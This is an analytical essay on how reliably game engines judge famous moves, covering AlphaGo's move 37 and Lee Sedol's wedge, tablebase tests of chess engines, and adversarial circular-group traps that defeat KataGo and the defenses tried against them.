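Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page calls move 37 "pivotal", in line with Hassabis's description. Accounts from 2016 disagree about at what point Lee lost the game. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) quotes Lee as saying he never felt he was leading. It also reports that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning was high from about halfway, when the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead. In DeepMind's match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed the loss on mistakes Lee made late in the game, when he was short of time.

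In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Regan cited an expert commentary that put Lee ahead for several stretches after move 37, while AlphaGo's evaluations reportedly showed it with a steady advantage late in the game. Regan asked who besides AlphaGo could check the human commentators' opinions. At the time, no other program was strong enough to settle the disagreement.

We can now check move 37 with KataGo, whose evaluation also stays nearly level for the two or three moves that follow. The stone could still have become useful a hundred moves later. But the other good moves available to AlphaGo would have brought other advantages, so the stone's usefulness wouldn't show that AlphaGo needed it to win.

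The move may have hurt Lee in a way that engines don't measure. Each player had two hours, so Lee's 15 minutes of thought used about an eighth of his time. By the last quarter of the game, he had only one minute per move, and Regan thought he stumbled for lack of time. Regan compared the psychological blow to the one Kasparov suffered in his match with Deep Blue, when he played about 200 rating points below his usual level. A surprising move could have had the same effect even if it wasn't especially good.

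### The wedge at L11

Lee was 3–0 down in the match and playing White in game 4. He took territory around the edge and let AlphaGo build a large sphere of influence in the center, planning to break into it later. Lee had been trying this strategy since game 2 without success, according to *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (Garlock, 2016).

With move 78, Lee played a wedge, placing a stone at L11 between black stones at K11 and M11. It threatened to split Black's stones and free the white stones they surrounded. The wedge stone had only two liberties, L12 above it and L10 below. Black could have played L10, threatening to capture the stone on the next move. AlphaGo played K10 instead, which took away neither liberty. White's group eventually broke out, and AlphaGo followed with a series of poor moves before resigning after move 180.

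Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" in American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), published the day of the game. By the next day, he had gone through the game carefully and was convinced the move didn't work. Garlock reports that the DeepMind team was still trying to understand why AlphaGo had answered it so badly.

Other professionals had similar doubts, collected in the online discussion that apetresc (2016) opened as *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*. Kim Myungwan, commentating live for the American Go Association, found nothing for White after L10. Neither did the Chinese professional Zhang Dongyue after the game. Another professional, An Younggil, gave this line as Black's strongest:

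| Black | White |
|---|---|
| L10 | J11 |
| J10 | G11 |
| F10 | K12 |
| G10 | |

Black's last move is essential because it protects against a cut further up the board. A participant in the discussion overlooked this move and at first concluded that White could break out or at least start a complicated fight.

L10 doesn't necessarily end the game immediately. Another analysis posted in the discussion had White settle for reducing Black's territory at the top by about 10 points and gaining about 15 on the right. Its author thought White would be in some difficulty but close enough to play on. The wedge became famous for rescuing the stones in the center, and it doesn't do that even in this line.

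Many of the people who praised the move had apparently not considered the reply at L10. Solomon, another participant, checked the broadcasts of Gu Li and Ke Jie, two of China's best players, and found that both had discussed the wedge without covering this reply. An said he hadn't seen it during the game either.

At the press conference, Lee said that he had found no alternative to move 78, had feared he was losing again, and was puzzled by all the praise for the move.

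### AlphaGo's reply and the repaired version

Maddison says that AlphaGo also gave move 78 a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. This matters because a Go program searches mainly the moves its policy network considers likely. In the usual form of this search, each move gets a bonus that is added to its estimated value, and the program examines the move with the highest total. For a move it hasn't tried yet, the bonus is

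bonus = constant × policy prior × √(playouts so far)

where a playout is one round of the search. With the same number of playouts, a move with a prior of 25% gets a bonus 2,500 times as large as one with a prior of 1 in 10,000. To give the unlikely move an equally large bonus, the search would need 2,500², or about 6 million, times as many playouts.

AlphaGo had therefore probably done little analysis of the wedge before Lee played it. It then took about a minute to reply, its usual time. A longer search might not have helped, because AlphaGo was slow to detect the damage. Hassabis wrote in a message quoted in the discussion that the mistake came at move 79 but that AlphaGo only detected it "on around move 87".

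Three months later, Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team spoke about the error at Leiden University. His slide listed two possible causes, according to notes on the talk in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a discussion started by wineandgolover. The refutation may have been too deep in the search, or the value network, which estimates the chance of winning, may have been trained on too few similar positions. Huang said the latest version answered the wedge correctly.

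Wikipedia's *AlphaGo* describes this as a patch for a logical weakness, but according to the notes, the team mostly just trained the program further. This difference affects how much can be inferred from the correct answer. General training that fixed this position would probably have fixed others too. If the team had added positions like this one to the training data, the program might have learned to handle this one famous position while keeping similar weaknesses elsewhere. An audience member asked how many more such weaknesses the network had, but one corrected position isn't enough to tell.

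NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores A Win Against Computer* (2016) reports that DeepMind's programmers said they weren't good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves.

### Leela Zero and KataGo at move 78

In 2018, a member of a Go forum tested Lee's move 78, the wedge at L11, using Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo's self-taught successor. From the position after move 77, Leela Zero gave Black a winning chance of more than 80%, and in 5 million playouts its search never included L11.

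A search's failure to try a move is little evidence that the move is bad, because the search skipped it based only on its network's prediction that it wasn't worth trying. The tester recognized this and entered the wedge by hand to see how the program would respond.

Playing Black, Leela Zero made the same replies as AlphaGo even after a million playouts, starting with the mistake at K10. It first differed at move 83, where it chose L14 instead of AlphaGo's N8. The tester then let the program play both sides, with 2 million playouts per move. Black won by resignation when White's winning chance fell below 10%.

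The tester concluded that the wedge hadn't been good enough to win. But Leela Zero had missed L10, the reply that refutes the wedge most directly, so the test gives no independent support for that refutation. The result does suggest that Black may still have been winning after K10. If so, AlphaGo lost the game partly through its later moves, and its mistake at move 79 was not decisive by itself. This was only one game, though, and the program playing White may have missed chances that Lee would have found.

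KataGo did better, remaining steady after the wedge and keeping a comfortable lead for Black in AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020). KataGo has weaknesses too, and Wu trusts programs least in sharp fights like this one. But its assessment agrees with variations that professionals worked out without it in 2016, so the case against move 78 depends less on KataGo than the case for move 37 does.

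### A steady evaluation in game 5

In September 2016, DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, wrote them with two top Chinese players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"*). The commentaries include the evaluations AlphaGo made during the games, so they are a counterpart to Deep Blue's logs.

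The commentary on the last game, *Game 5* (Fan, 2016), refers back to the error in game 4. At move 58 of game 5, AlphaGo made an exchange that let one of its own groups die. Many commentators had already found a better continuation, and Fan wondered whether AlphaGo had made "another critical blunder". In the data, its estimated chance of winning had hardly changed. Fan concluded that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4", although the exchange was foolish for anyone looking for the best move.

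The rest of the game supports this reading. AlphaGo used the dead stones to gain territory at the bottom of the board, and its estimated winning chance rose above 70% by move 68 and to 92% by move 144. It won after 280 moves.

But the steady evaluation at move 58 is weak evidence by itself. In game 4, AlphaGo's evaluation also stayed steady after its mistake at move 79 and fell only around move 87. A program that misjudges a position may not lower its evaluation after a blunder, so a steady evaluation can mean either that the move was harmless or that the program missed the problem. Lee's play may also explain AlphaGo's recovery. Fan thought Lee became overconfident after killing the group and retreated at move 79 when he should have pushed into the center. AlphaGo's analysis rated the outcome after that push as uncertain.

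### Famous moves as evidence

Google DeepMind's page still describes Lee's wedge as "just as unlikely and inventive" as AlphaGo's shoulder hit. Both moves had an estimated 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, but AlphaGo's was sound and Lee's had a refutation. A move's rarity in human play is therefore weak evidence of its quality. Rarity does help explain why both moves became famous, since they surprised nearly everyone watching.

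Experts' first reaction to move 37 was based on a rule of thumb about the fifth line that turned out to be less reliable than they believed. The later praise was closer to the truth, but it treated one of several good moves as uniquely brilliant. AlphaGo's victory probably encouraged this exaggeration, much as good outcomes led students in Baron and Hershey's experiments to rate decisions higher. Wu adds that other surprises from Go programs have since had a much bigger influence on professional play.

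Expert opinions about move 78 were most reliable when they included a variation. Kim and Zhang had examined the reply at L10 and could say what happened next, and Redmond expressed his doubts after a careful review. Their conclusion agrees with KataGo's, while most of the praise came from people who had not examined that reply. When expert opinion is used as evidence about a famous move, whether the expert checked the best reply matters more than how strong or numerous the move's admirers are.

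The wedge can be refuted, but that doesn't make it a bad choice. If Black was already winning after move 77, every white move would lose against perfect play, and by that standard the wedge was no worse than any other move. In practice, Lee needed the move most likely to make AlphaGo go wrong. KataGo is poorly suited to identifying that move because it doesn't make AlphaGo's mistake. Leela Zero is more informative because it made the same wrong reply, which suggests that the wedge was hard for programs of this type to answer and that AlphaGo's error was not just an accident.

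The most direct test would be to give the 2016 version of AlphaGo the position after move 77 many times, try the wedge and White's other options, and count how often each led to a win. Only DeepMind could run this test, and it retired AlphaGo in 2017.

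## Referees tested against perfect play

Nobody can prove whether KataGo is right about a position as early as AlphaGo's move 37, but near the end of some games a program can calculate the exact answer. Researchers at the University of Alberta have used such positions to grade the engines.

### Working backwards from checkmate

To build a chess tablebase, a program lists every legal position with a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king. It then labels the positions, starting from the end of the game:

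1. Every checkmate is a loss for the player to move.
2. A position is a win if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. A position is a loss if the player has legal moves but all of them lead to positions that are won for the opponent.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it finds nothing new to label. Whatever remains is a draw.

Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first. The labels are exact because the program never estimates who is better.

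Tablebases are exact only for the rules the program assumes. Ken Thompson's 1983 tablebase proved that two bishops generally beat a knight, an ending that theorists had considered drawn if the defender reached a certain position. But the proof ignored the 50-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which used tablebases to grade human play, treats the effect of such rules as negligible for that purpose.

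Each additional piece makes the tables far larger. There are about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ legal positions with seven pieces and 90 times as many with eight. In February 2026, Lichess' *Op1* announced a partial eight-piece tablebase, built by Marc Bourzutschky. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn block each other's path on the same file. These positions make up 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that players reach.

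The new tables settle some famous endings. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match, Kasparov could have drawn against Karpov only by moving a bishop to the corner on move 66. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the tables confirm it. They also show that Tigran Petrosian had a winning position in a 1976 game against Viktor Korchnoi that ended in a draw.

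### A checkers proof from 1900

Exact results have also overturned published proofs. In 1800, an article in a checkers journal presented a position and argued that White would win with correct play. Other players disputed this for a century, until a 1900 paper convinced them that White wins. The position became known as the "100-year position".

In 1997, the checkers grandmaster Don Lafferty asked Jonathan Schaeffer to confirm the result with Chinook, the University of Alberta's checkers program. According to Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence*, Chinook found in a split second that the position is a draw. Lafferty then saw that the accepted proof had an error on the third move, which dozens of experts had missed.

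Chinook had complete results for all of the about 444 billion positions with up to eight pieces. Schaeffer and Lake (1996) report in *Solving the Game of Checkers* that checking its library of 60,000 opening positions by computer also produced hundreds of corrections to published analysis.

Strong programs can also be wrong surprisingly often. After researchers solved the African board game awari in 2002, they graded the moves of two championship-level programs that people had assumed were almost perfect. Husna and Müller note that the programs played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

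### What counts as a mistake

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on every nontrivial ending with three or four pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the true result, by turning a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out positions that were already lost and those where every move led to the same result.

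This definition doesn't account for how long a win takes. A program could keep a won position for 50 moves without making progress, and the opponent could then claim a draw, even though none of the program's moves would count as a mistake. The definition also leaves out Riis's point that some drawing moves give the opponent more chances to go wrong.

### How many mistakes search removes

Haque and colleagues compared two versions of Leela's neural network. The weak one, from early in training, was rated 1717, and the strong one 3062. They tested each network first alone, where it played the move with the highest policy prior, and then with a search of 400 playouts.

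In 20.6 million four-piece positions, the weak network made mistakes in 10% without search and 0.8% with it. The strong network made mistakes in 0.23% without search. With 400 playouts, it made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions.

For a five-piece test, Haque (2021), in a thesis also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, chose king, queen and rook against king and queen, an ending that includes very long wins. The sample contained 830,716 positions. The table gives the strong network's error rates as percentages of positions:

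| Playouts per move | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0092 | 0.2306 | 1.8573 |
| 400 | 0 | 0.0034 | 0.0857 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.0012 | 0.0516 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0278 |

At 400 playouts, Leela's error rate is about 25 times higher with five pieces than with four. Part of the increase may come from the choice of a difficult ending, so the figures don't show how often Leela errs with 20 pieces on the board.

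Mistakes were most common in rare kinds of position. Draws are rare in endings with a queen against a rook, which the side with the queen usually wins. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of the draws but only 0.15% of the wins. Search reduced both rates, but the rate for draws was then about 20 times the rate for wins. The network's training probably included few such positions, although Haque and colleagues didn't count them.

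A long win isn't necessarily hard. The longest win in the five-piece ending takes 131 ply, and Leela immediately chose a correct first move.

### Better on average, worse in some endings

Leela's strong network did at least as well as its weak one in all nine endings that Haque and colleagues tested. A comparison between two strong engines was less one-sided. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested both engines on 17 endings with three to five pieces, without search. Overall, Leela made mistakes in 1.24% of positions and Stockfish in 1.54%, but the order depended on the ending:

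| Pieces besides the kings | True result | Stockfish's mistakes (%) | Leela's mistakes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | Win | 1.63 | 0.23 |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 7.5 | 3.55 |
| Queen and bishop against pawn | Win | 0.40 | 1.14 |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Draw | 0.54 | 3.44 |

Leela was better in most four-piece endings and Stockfish in most five-piece ones. Both were weak in drawn positions with a queen against a rook.

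Some mistakes would surprise a human player. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, White's natural plan is to capture the pawn. Yet White was already attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish misplayed, compared with 57.5% of those it played correctly.

These error rates don't describe Stockfish as analysts normally use it. Sadmine and colleagues limited it to a rating of 2850, which may have caused some of the mistakes. Stockfish also relies heavily on search, and when they let both engines search 400 nodes in four groups of positions, the mistakes fell sharply, though Leela remained ahead. Both engines have had several newer versions since.

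### When a longer search gives a worse answer

Search usually corrects the network's mistakes, but Haque found positions where it replaced a correct move with a wrong one. In one five-piece position, White is in check and has two winning replies and three that only draw. Leela's network chose a winning move, and so did the search for its first 36 playouts. The search then switched to a drawing move, later to another, and returned to a winning move only after 80,187 playouts.

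This happens because the search gradually relies less on the policy prior and more on the network's evaluations of later positions. If those evaluations are wrong in the same direction, a longer search adds more bad evidence. The search recovers only when it reaches deeper positions that the network evaluates correctly.

The evaluations behind such mistakes can be very close. Leela's network scores positions from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. In a pawn ending, it gave a drawing king move 0.146 and the winning pawn move 0.105. The true values are 0 and 1, so the network rated the moves almost equal and ranked them in the wrong order. The search needed 2,700 playouts to correct this.

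### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no equivalent of a chess tablebase because the board fills up instead of emptying. But late in the game, safe stones can divide the board into small regions that don't affect one another. A solver that Martin Müller developed in the 1990s uses this to calculate perfect play, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long. Husna (2024), in *Analyzing KataGo*, describes the procedure:

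1. The solver identifies stones and territory that are provably safe, and treats each remaining area as a separate small game.
2. It works out every relevant sequence of moves within each area. These include several moves in a row by one player, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere.
3. From the final scores, it calculates each area's value, which depends on who moves there first.
4. It compares how much each possible move would improve the player's position, a quantity called the move's incentive. If one incentive is at least as good as all the others, that move is optimal. If the best incentives can't be ranked against one another, the solver searches those moves to find the best result.

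Husna tested KataGo on 22 puzzles by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe, in which White wins by half a point with perfect play. Husna also tested modified versions that the solver could handle, and two larger sets of positions derived from them. Unlike attacks designed to trick KataGo, these were ordinary, if difficult, endgame problems. The table shows how often it found a correct move, averaged over five runs:

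| Positions | Strong network alone (%) | With 100 playouts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 22 original puzzles | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| 22 modified puzzles | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| 126 positions from perfectly played games | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| 371 simplified positions from one large puzzle | 99.6 | 99.7 |

The puzzles usually have one or two winning moves, while positions in the larger sets often have four to ten. The same program therefore appears about 74% or nearly 100% accurate, depending on which positions the tester chooses.

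Husna also had KataGo play against the solver from 120 of the positions from perfect games. KataGo, playing White, won 109 games (90.8%). When the solver played White instead, it won all 120. Winning a game requires a series of correct moves, so the success rate can be lower than for single moves. If each move had an independent 98.3% chance of being correct, the chance of six correct moves in a row would be about 90%. The starting positions came from only nine puzzles, so KataGo's 11 losses may reflect just a few weaknesses. The thesis gives the search limit as 100 visits per move, while Husna and Müller's later paper gives 500.

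More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with 200,000 visits. Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo estimated White's chance of winning there at 30 to 34%, when the true figure was 100%.

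KataGo was least accurate when it had to rank moves of similar value. In positions with a clear best incentive, its strong network with 100 playouts preserved the best result 97.6% of the time in the perfect games and 100% of the time in the simplified positions. But it chose the move with the best incentive only 85% of the time in the perfect games and 73.8% in the simplified positions. Most of its other choices led to the same result, so they weren't mistakes by the chess definition. Still, an analyst who assumed that KataGo's first choice was the most valuable move would often be wrong.

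### What average accuracy means for one decision

An analyst who uses a strong engine to check a weaker one mostly cares about the moves on which the two engines disagree. A referee can be right almost all the time and still be unreliable on those moves, because they include a large share of its mistakes.

Call a position disputed if exactly one of the two programs preserves the true result. Let *a* be the predecessor's error rate, *b* the referee's, and *c* the share of positions that both get wrong. Then

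share of disputes in which the referee is wrong = (*b* − *c*) / (*a* + *b* − 2*c*)

If the referee makes fewer mistakes than the predecessor, this share can't exceed *b*/(*a* + *b*). The Alberta figures give very different results for three possible checks:

| Referee | Predecessor | Positions | Disputes in which the referee is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela with 400 playouts | Leela without search | All four-piece endings tested by Haque and colleagues | At most 1.5% |
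| Leela without search | Stockfish without search | All 17 endings tested by Sadmine and colleagues | At most 45% |
| Leela without search | Stockfish without search | Draws with queen and rook against pawn | At least 86% |

In the second check, Leela is right in almost 99% of positions but could be wrong in nearly half the disputes. In the third, Stockfish is the better judge even though Leela has the lower error rate overall, so an analyst who knew only the two averages would choose the wrong referee for that ending.

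Such weaknesses are even harder to detect from an Elo rating. In the forum discussion *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), a user reported 50,000 fast games between Stockfish with six-piece tablebases and Stockfish without them. The tablebases added only 1.3 Elo points, with a margin of error of 1.5. Either Stockfish already plays these endings almost perfectly or its mistakes there rarely decide a game, and we can't tell which from the match result.

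Results from complete games can also be misleading about how well a program handles unfamiliar positions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small programs modeled on AlphaZero and graded them with exact solvers. One of the games was Chomp, in which players take turns removing squares from a rectangular grid and the player left with the last one loses. A version that had learned partly from the solver's answers played 60 complete games on a 10×11 board without a mistake, but it chose wrongly in six of 35 positions reached by random moves.

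Kong and colleagues also tested Connect Four, where a program trained without the solver's help played no perfect games in 60. It matched the solver on 78.5% of its moves but in only 59% of randomly reached positions. Their standard is stricter than the Alberta one because the solver ranks a fast win above a slow one. These were small programs that the researchers trained themselves, so the percentages don't apply to KataGo or Stockfish.

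When no exact answer exists, an analyst can repeat the search with different limits and see whether the verdict changes. This would have exposed Leela's uncertainty in the five-piece position only if the limits had been far enough apart, because every search between 37 and 80,187 playouts chose a drawing move.

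## Mistakes that strong Go programs have in common

Giving a program more time doesn't help much if it makes the same mistake at every depth. In 2022, researchers discovered that KataGo could lose a huge group of stones that an amateur would easily have saved. In five such positions, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits, or rounds of search, about 100 times as many as programs typically use in tournaments against each other. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, so someone using one of them to check another could have missed it.

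### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found the weakness by training a program solely to beat KataGo. Their attacker started from a random network, played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained program would lose every game against the full-strength version, so the researchers began with early versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

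The first attacker exploited the rule that a Go game ends when both players pass. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%, when the true figure was 1.2%. The attacker's own network gave an almost exactly correct estimate, although the attacker was a much weaker player that lost to human amateurs and had trained for only 20 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day).

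A ban on early passing stopped this attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the patched program, and the attacker found a more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

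The attacker was otherwise a poor player. In more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, it reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. An Elo rating can't represent such a player, because the formula predicts that if the attacker beats KataGo and KataGo beats every human, the attacker will beat every human too.

### How KataGo loses a circular group

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes a typical game. At move 20, the attacker started a small group, dead by normal standards, in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined up into a ring. From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring from outside. At any time before move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It didn't play them and lost by 83.5 points.

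KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game and collapses just before the capture. In another example, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250 and above 99% at move 254. It swung three more times before the attacker captured the group at move 273. An analyst who used KataGo to grade its own play would have seen almost no drop in the estimate at the decisive mistakes and would have blamed later moves.

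To test whether the ring itself caused the error, Wang and colleagues changed the color of one stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and left the best move the same, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.

More search helped in some positions. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and had it search again from the last position it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a correct move first in eight of the ten. But attackers trained against deeper searches learned to set longer traps, in which the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six.

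### The same weakness in other programs

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. These success rates are low, but a novice would normally have no chance. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still predicted its opponents' replies with KataGo's network.

Human players provided better evidence that strong Go programs share this weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to set the trap without a computer. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Pelrine also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on KGS, and even beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Other people used the trap against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, which was made by the Chinese company Tencent.

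Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned from their own games, not KataGo's, and an early version of KataGo had already beaten both. KataGo was therefore a stronger successor with the same weakness. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for analysis since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

A much earlier version of KataGo was harder to trap in this way. The researchers attribute this to the unnecessary defensive moves it often made when far ahead, some of which happened to save the group. As KataGo improved, it stopped making these moves and lost the protection they gave.

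### Three defenses

In December 2022, Wu started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the trap was under way. Within months, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, in which Wu had raised the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. They also tried two defenses of their own. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network. The table shows how often each attacker won, in percent, by the number of visits the defending program used:

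| Defending program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original circular attack | – | 97 | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 91 | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New circular attack | – | 65 | 27 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another circular attack | – | 75 | 56 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | – | 59 | 42 |
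| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 81 | 4 | – |
| New type of network | Adapted circular attack | – | – | 78 |

All three defenses made attacks harder, but none stopped an attacker trained specifically to beat it. To a human, the new circular traps differed only slightly from the old ones and were about as easy to avoid. KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule.

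The nine rounds also made the program weaker overall. It lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 version, equivalent to a deficit of about 115 Elo points. Someone choosing a referee by rating would have picked the older program, even though it was more vulnerable to the original trap.

The "gift" attack exploits a different mistake. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. Wu explains in *Beyond the Board*, an online discussion of this research, that the exact version of this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, where the gift is usually harmless. Wu found that changing the superko rule didn't change the network's predictions, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule.

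KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. Wu suggested that the mistake arises because such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and this method fails on large groups. To test this, Tseng and colleagues made the new network a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, it reached the level of top professionals, but the same trap still worked against it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network combining both designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

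### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still improving through public training, according to its release notes from May, and has since gained transformer networks of its own. The analysis service AI Sensei has adopted them. Its announcement, *Transformers are here*, reports that they produce fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no figures and doesn't mention circular groups. The games the vision transformer lost suggest that the new design won't remove the weakness with circular groups by itself, although KataGo's training also includes examples of the trap.

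*AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July. Shin started each game with a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and couldn't calculate during Shin's turns. According to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), Shin won the second game by settling much of the board early and protecting his lead. That is a normal way to use a handicap, so the game provides little evidence about whether KataGo still misjudges circular groups.

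### Problem 120

Strong programs can also fail together on a position that nobody designed to fool them. The *Igo Hatsuyōron* is a Japanese collection of Go problems from 1713, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. The problem contains a rare standoff called a hanezeki and a race between large groups to capture each other. The race leaves no margin for error, and some early choices matter a hundred moves later.

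In a 2019 blog post published by Jane Street, the trading firm that supported KataGo's early development, Wu reported that all earlier programs had almost completely failed to understand the problem, including KataGo's version from that June. Wu then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, using 28 graphics processors. About 70% of the training games started from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games to preserve KataGo's general skill.

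About a sixth of the games based on the problem began from the original position. The others began partway through known human solutions or KataGo's own preferred lines. Wu didn't tell the program which moves humans thought were best. Because the aim is to find the best possible score, one side received compensation points to make each game roughly even by KataGo's current estimate, so a player who gave away a point or two could lose.

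KataGo's specialized network confirmed most of the surprising tactics that humans had found, including one of the strangest, a move called the guzumi, which it rediscovered only in the last few days of training. The best human solution had Black winning by three points, but the network found three new moves with which White appeared to win by one or two.

Human analysts have largely accepted this. Redecker's *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2015)* gives a solution from 2020 in which White wins by two points if Black is assumed to have started the game, and by one point if White is. Redecker's *Igo Hatsuyôron 120* (2022) adds that KataGo's best line stayed the same when it explored new variations. This is only modest support, since a program can repeat its own mistake.

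Humans also continued to correct KataGo. *Igo Hatsuyôron 120 (2022)* credits Harry Fearnley, a member of the group that did the analysis, with finding a better follow-up for Black after one of the program's favored moves. It also warns that KataGo perceives some positions differently from people, so readers should treat its results there with caution.

It's unclear how much KataGo could have found without human help. Cassandra (2019) argues in *KataGo @ Igo Hatsuyoron 120* that no AI would have had a chance without the earlier work of the professional Fujisawa Hideyuki and his study group. Wu trained KataGo using positions from human solutions, and left open whether starting only from the original position would have worked.

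General strength had not been enough because the problem depends on shapes and exact move counts that rarely matter in normal games. Search couldn't make up for this, since a program's network doesn't change while it searches. A person who works out why one variation fails can use that lesson in the next. *Igo Hatsuyōron 120 (2019)* compares Go programs to patients who remember the distant past but can't form new memories. The week of training changed the network, so lessons from one variation could be applied to others.

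### Why self-play leaves these mistakes in place

A program that learns by self-play can correct its mistakes only in positions it reaches. Circular groups are rare in normal games, and when one appears, both sides misjudge it in the same way. If both treat the group as safe, neither tries to capture it, so it survives and the result seems to confirm the wrong evaluation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause of the weakness for this kind of reason, though they can't rule out a more general problem with neural networks.

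The mistake barely affects the program's rating. Suppose a circular group decides one game in 10,000, and the program loses that game when it would otherwise have had an even chance of winning. Correcting the mistake would raise its average score by 0.005 percentage points, or about 0.03 Elo points. A successor can therefore gain hundreds of Elo points from better play elsewhere and still make the same mistake.

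### When the mistakes matter

Because these failures are so rare, there is good reason to trust KataGo's average evaluations of human play. If it misjudged one move in 10,000 by the full 100 percentage points, a player's average loss would change by only 0.01 percentage points. The failures therefore don't undermine the finding that professionals' decisions improved after 2016. They also cast little doubt on KataGo's favorable evaluation of move 37, which AlphaGo played in a quiet position.

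A verdict on a single unusual position is less protected from shared mistakes, and unusual positions are often the ones people ask about. Problem 120 is an extreme example, but Wu noted in 2019 that long-distance fights and unfamiliar shapes also caused trouble for programs in ordinary games.

When a verdict is important, it therefore makes sense to search for the strong referee's weak points as well. One quick test is to make a small change that shouldn't affect the result, such as breaking a ring, and see whether the evaluation jumps. Another test, which takes more compute, is to train a copy of the referee on the disputed position, as Wu did for problem 120. That took about 200 GPU-days, compared with 2,223 for the original circular attacker. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that looks for situations a program handles badly and doesn't require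 training an opponent first.

The referee may be unreliable even if the search finds nothing. During the nine rounds of defense, three versions of KataGo appeared robust because the attackers trained against them rarely won, but the final attacker beat all three.

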